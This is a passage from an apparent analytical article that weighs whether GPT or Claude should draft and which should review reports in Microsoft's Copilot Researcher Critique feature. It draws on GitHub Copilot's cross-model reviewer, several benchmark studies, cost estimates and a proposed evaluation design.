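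Agreement between the models isn't always a reliable reason to stop. Song describes an earlier pilot of his in which later reviewers could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and simply confirmed them. In another of his studies, a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more of the real errors. Both studies used a single model throughout, so two different models might do better. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) tested repeated passes between a writer and an editor, using small models and short stories. It reports that quality scores kept rising over five loops, but by much less in the later ones. A fixed limit of one return pass, confined to the sentences Claude changed, would be a cautious start.

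The designs also differ in cost. One draft takes many model calls because the drafting model searches repeatedly, so the estimates below count drafts and reviews instead of calls. A draft costs 1 unit and a review costs 0.2, based on the 20% extra that Axios reported for Critique and assuming that both models cost the same.

| Design | Drafts | Reviews | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique as announced | 1, by GPT | 1, by Claude | 1.2 |
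| Role swapping | 1, by either model | 1, by the other | 1.2 |
| Mutual review with one return pass | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Mutual review with two full exchanges | 1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Two drafts, each reviewed by the other model | 2 | 2 | 2.4, plus merging |

The last row is close to a proposal by a reader called Alezandru in a comment under Anand's post. Each model would answer independently, see the other's answer, criticise it and revise, and then the models would vote. This would cost about as much as Council.

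### Neither design had appeared by December 2026

Microsoft's support page for Critique still describes only GPT drafting and Claude reviewing, as does the roadmap entry that Microsoft revised in August. Neither page lists an option to reverse the roles or a date for adding one.

At Ignite in November, Spataro wrote that "no single lab is the best at everything". He was describing Auto routing, which is different from having GPT review Claude's drafts, but his point is a reasonable argument for letting either model draft.

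For now, a user can approximate GPT's review of Claude's drafts by choosing Claude in Researcher's model picker and then giving the finished report to a GPT model to check. Asking for a list of problems is better than asking for a new version, because the user can then consider each objection before changing anything. GPT would have the report and its citations but not Claude's research notes.

### GPT already reviews Claude's work in GitHub Copilot

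GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already lets Claude and GPT review each other's work in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. In April 2026, GitHub added an experimental reviewer called Rubber Duck, which used GPT-5.4 to review Claude's work. On 7 May, GitHub added a Claude reviewer for sessions run by GPT and upgraded the reviewer of Claude's work to GPT-5.5.

GitHub tested the first arrangement on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. For example, if Sonnet had solved 40% of the problems and Opus 44%, closing that share of the gap would have brought Sonnet to about 43%. GitHub reported that the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take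 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

The gains are modest, and GitHub gave no margin of error. It also didn't report results with a second Claude model as the reviewer, so the result doesn't show that the reviewer had to come from another company. The examples of errors GPT caught are convincing, though. In one, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of the four categories from every search.

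Rubber Duck can read a project's files but can't edit them, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and doesn't comment on style. The model doing the work then decides what to change, and the user sees a summary of the criticism. Critique instead has the reviewer write the final version, and doesn't show the user what the reviewer changed.

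The timing of the review may matter even more. GitHub expects the largest benefit from reviewing the plan, before the agent has written any code. In Researcher, the equivalent would be for the second model to check the search plan for missing searches, such as one for the regulator's report. Critique reviews only after the draft is finished, when a missing source is much harder to fix.

### Experiments on who should write and who should review

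The programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, in which Claude's review rescued many of GPT's failing drafts, also tested the reverse order on the same 116 problems:

| Drafting model | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 passed | 104 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 passed | 106 | 96 |

GPT's review made Claude's work worse. It fixed 3 of the 10 failing programs and broke 13 of the 106 that worked. At those rates, the review would fix as many programs as it broke only if about 29% of Claude's drafts were wrong, but under 9% were. In one case, GPT replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests.

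The experiment doesn't establish that Claude should always be the reviewer. The drop from 106 to 96 was statistically significant, but the difference between the two mixed orders, 104 and 96, was not. Claude was also better at these programming problems, and a weaker reviewer can easily make good work worse, so the result may have more to do with ability than with order.

That explanation would also reconcile Xiang's result with GitHub's. In GitHub's test, GPT helped Claude Sonnet, a weaker model than Opus, and gave advice instead of rewriting the program. In Xiang's test, the reviewer had to submit a final program every time, with no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues suspect this encouraged GPT to rewrite too much.

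*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of openly available models, supports part of the case for this plan. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too. Using a model from another family as the checker often helped more than self-checking, but the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

The case for GPT as reviewer is stronger for research reports than for code. In Song's experiment, outside models reviewed Claude's tutorials better than Claude did, though a fresh Claude session did best on the code. He scored reviewers with F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. The top scores were about 41% on code and 42% on documents. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost outside model, scored lower overall than Claude did when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation.

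None of these experiments used a deep research agent, and the models they tested are already old. Office Watch was comparing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot by October. If the choice of which model drafts and which reviews depends on how well each does those jobs, any new release could change it.

### A test that would settle it for Researcher

Microsoft could answer the question by producing four reports on each task: one from GPT alone, one from Claude alone, one that GPT drafts and Claude reviews, and one that Claude drafts and GPT reviews. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

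| Report | Score | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT alone | 55 | – |
| GPT, reviewed by Claude | 58 | 3 |
| Claude alone | 59 | – |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT | 60 | 1 |

Claude may be the more useful reviewer, but the best reports could still come from having Claude draft. Claude alone may even beat Critique's pairing, in which GPT drafts and Claude reviews. This is plausible because in Xiang's test Claude alone passed 106 problems at $0.23 each, while GPT's drafts with Claude's review passed 104 at $0.44. Microsoft's comparison of Critique with single-model Researcher can't rule it out unless Claude was one of the single models, and Anand didn't specify which model he used.

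A test should compare the same GPT drafts with and without Claude's review, so that any difference comes from the review and not from a luckier search. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) similarly gave the same drafts to different revisers, using four openly available models. Among drafts that had not already succeeded, the choice of reviser changed the success rate by 45 to 77 percentage points, while the choice of drafting model made no statistically significant difference. In Researcher, the drafting model might well matter more than the reviewer, because it also does the searching.

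Reusing the same drafts across arrangements also saves money. Anand reported that Microsoft ran each of DRACO's 100 questions five times. At that scale, the test needs 500 drafts from each model and one review of each draft. If a draft costs 1 unit and a review 0.2, the total is about 1,200 units, compared with about 2,200 for running all four arrangements from scratch. Each model could also review its own drafts for comparison, which would cost another 200 units. Microsoft should average the five runs for each question before testing for significance.

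The judges need as much care as the drafts, since GPT and Claude would both be contestants. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same contest between coding agents running on those two models. Both judges preferred the GPT agent on average, but they differed in how strongly they preferred it and in which agent they picked in close cases. The two orders in Researcher could easily be close enough for the choice of judge to affect the result.

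*ActReview* (2026) shows a good way to do the judging. GPT-5.4, Claude and human annotators compared the same pairs of texts, shuffled and without system names. GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed on 86% of the comparisons in one task and 83% in the other, and each came within about two points of the humans' average win rates. For Researcher, a GPT judge, a Claude judge and one from a third family such as Gemini could score every report, with human experts checking a sample. An order of drafting and reviewing shouldn't count as better if it wins only when the judge is from the same family as its drafting model.

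The experts should also count the false claims in each draft and in its revision, because DRACO gives little credit for removing them. Some tasks should use company files, including conflicting versions of the same spreadsheet, to test whether the winning order also wins on the material office workers ask about.

If one order worked better on nearly every kind of task, Microsoft would have little reason to offer both. Role swapping would be worth building if GPT wrote better drafts for some questions and Claude for others, and if Auto could choose the better drafter before the research began.
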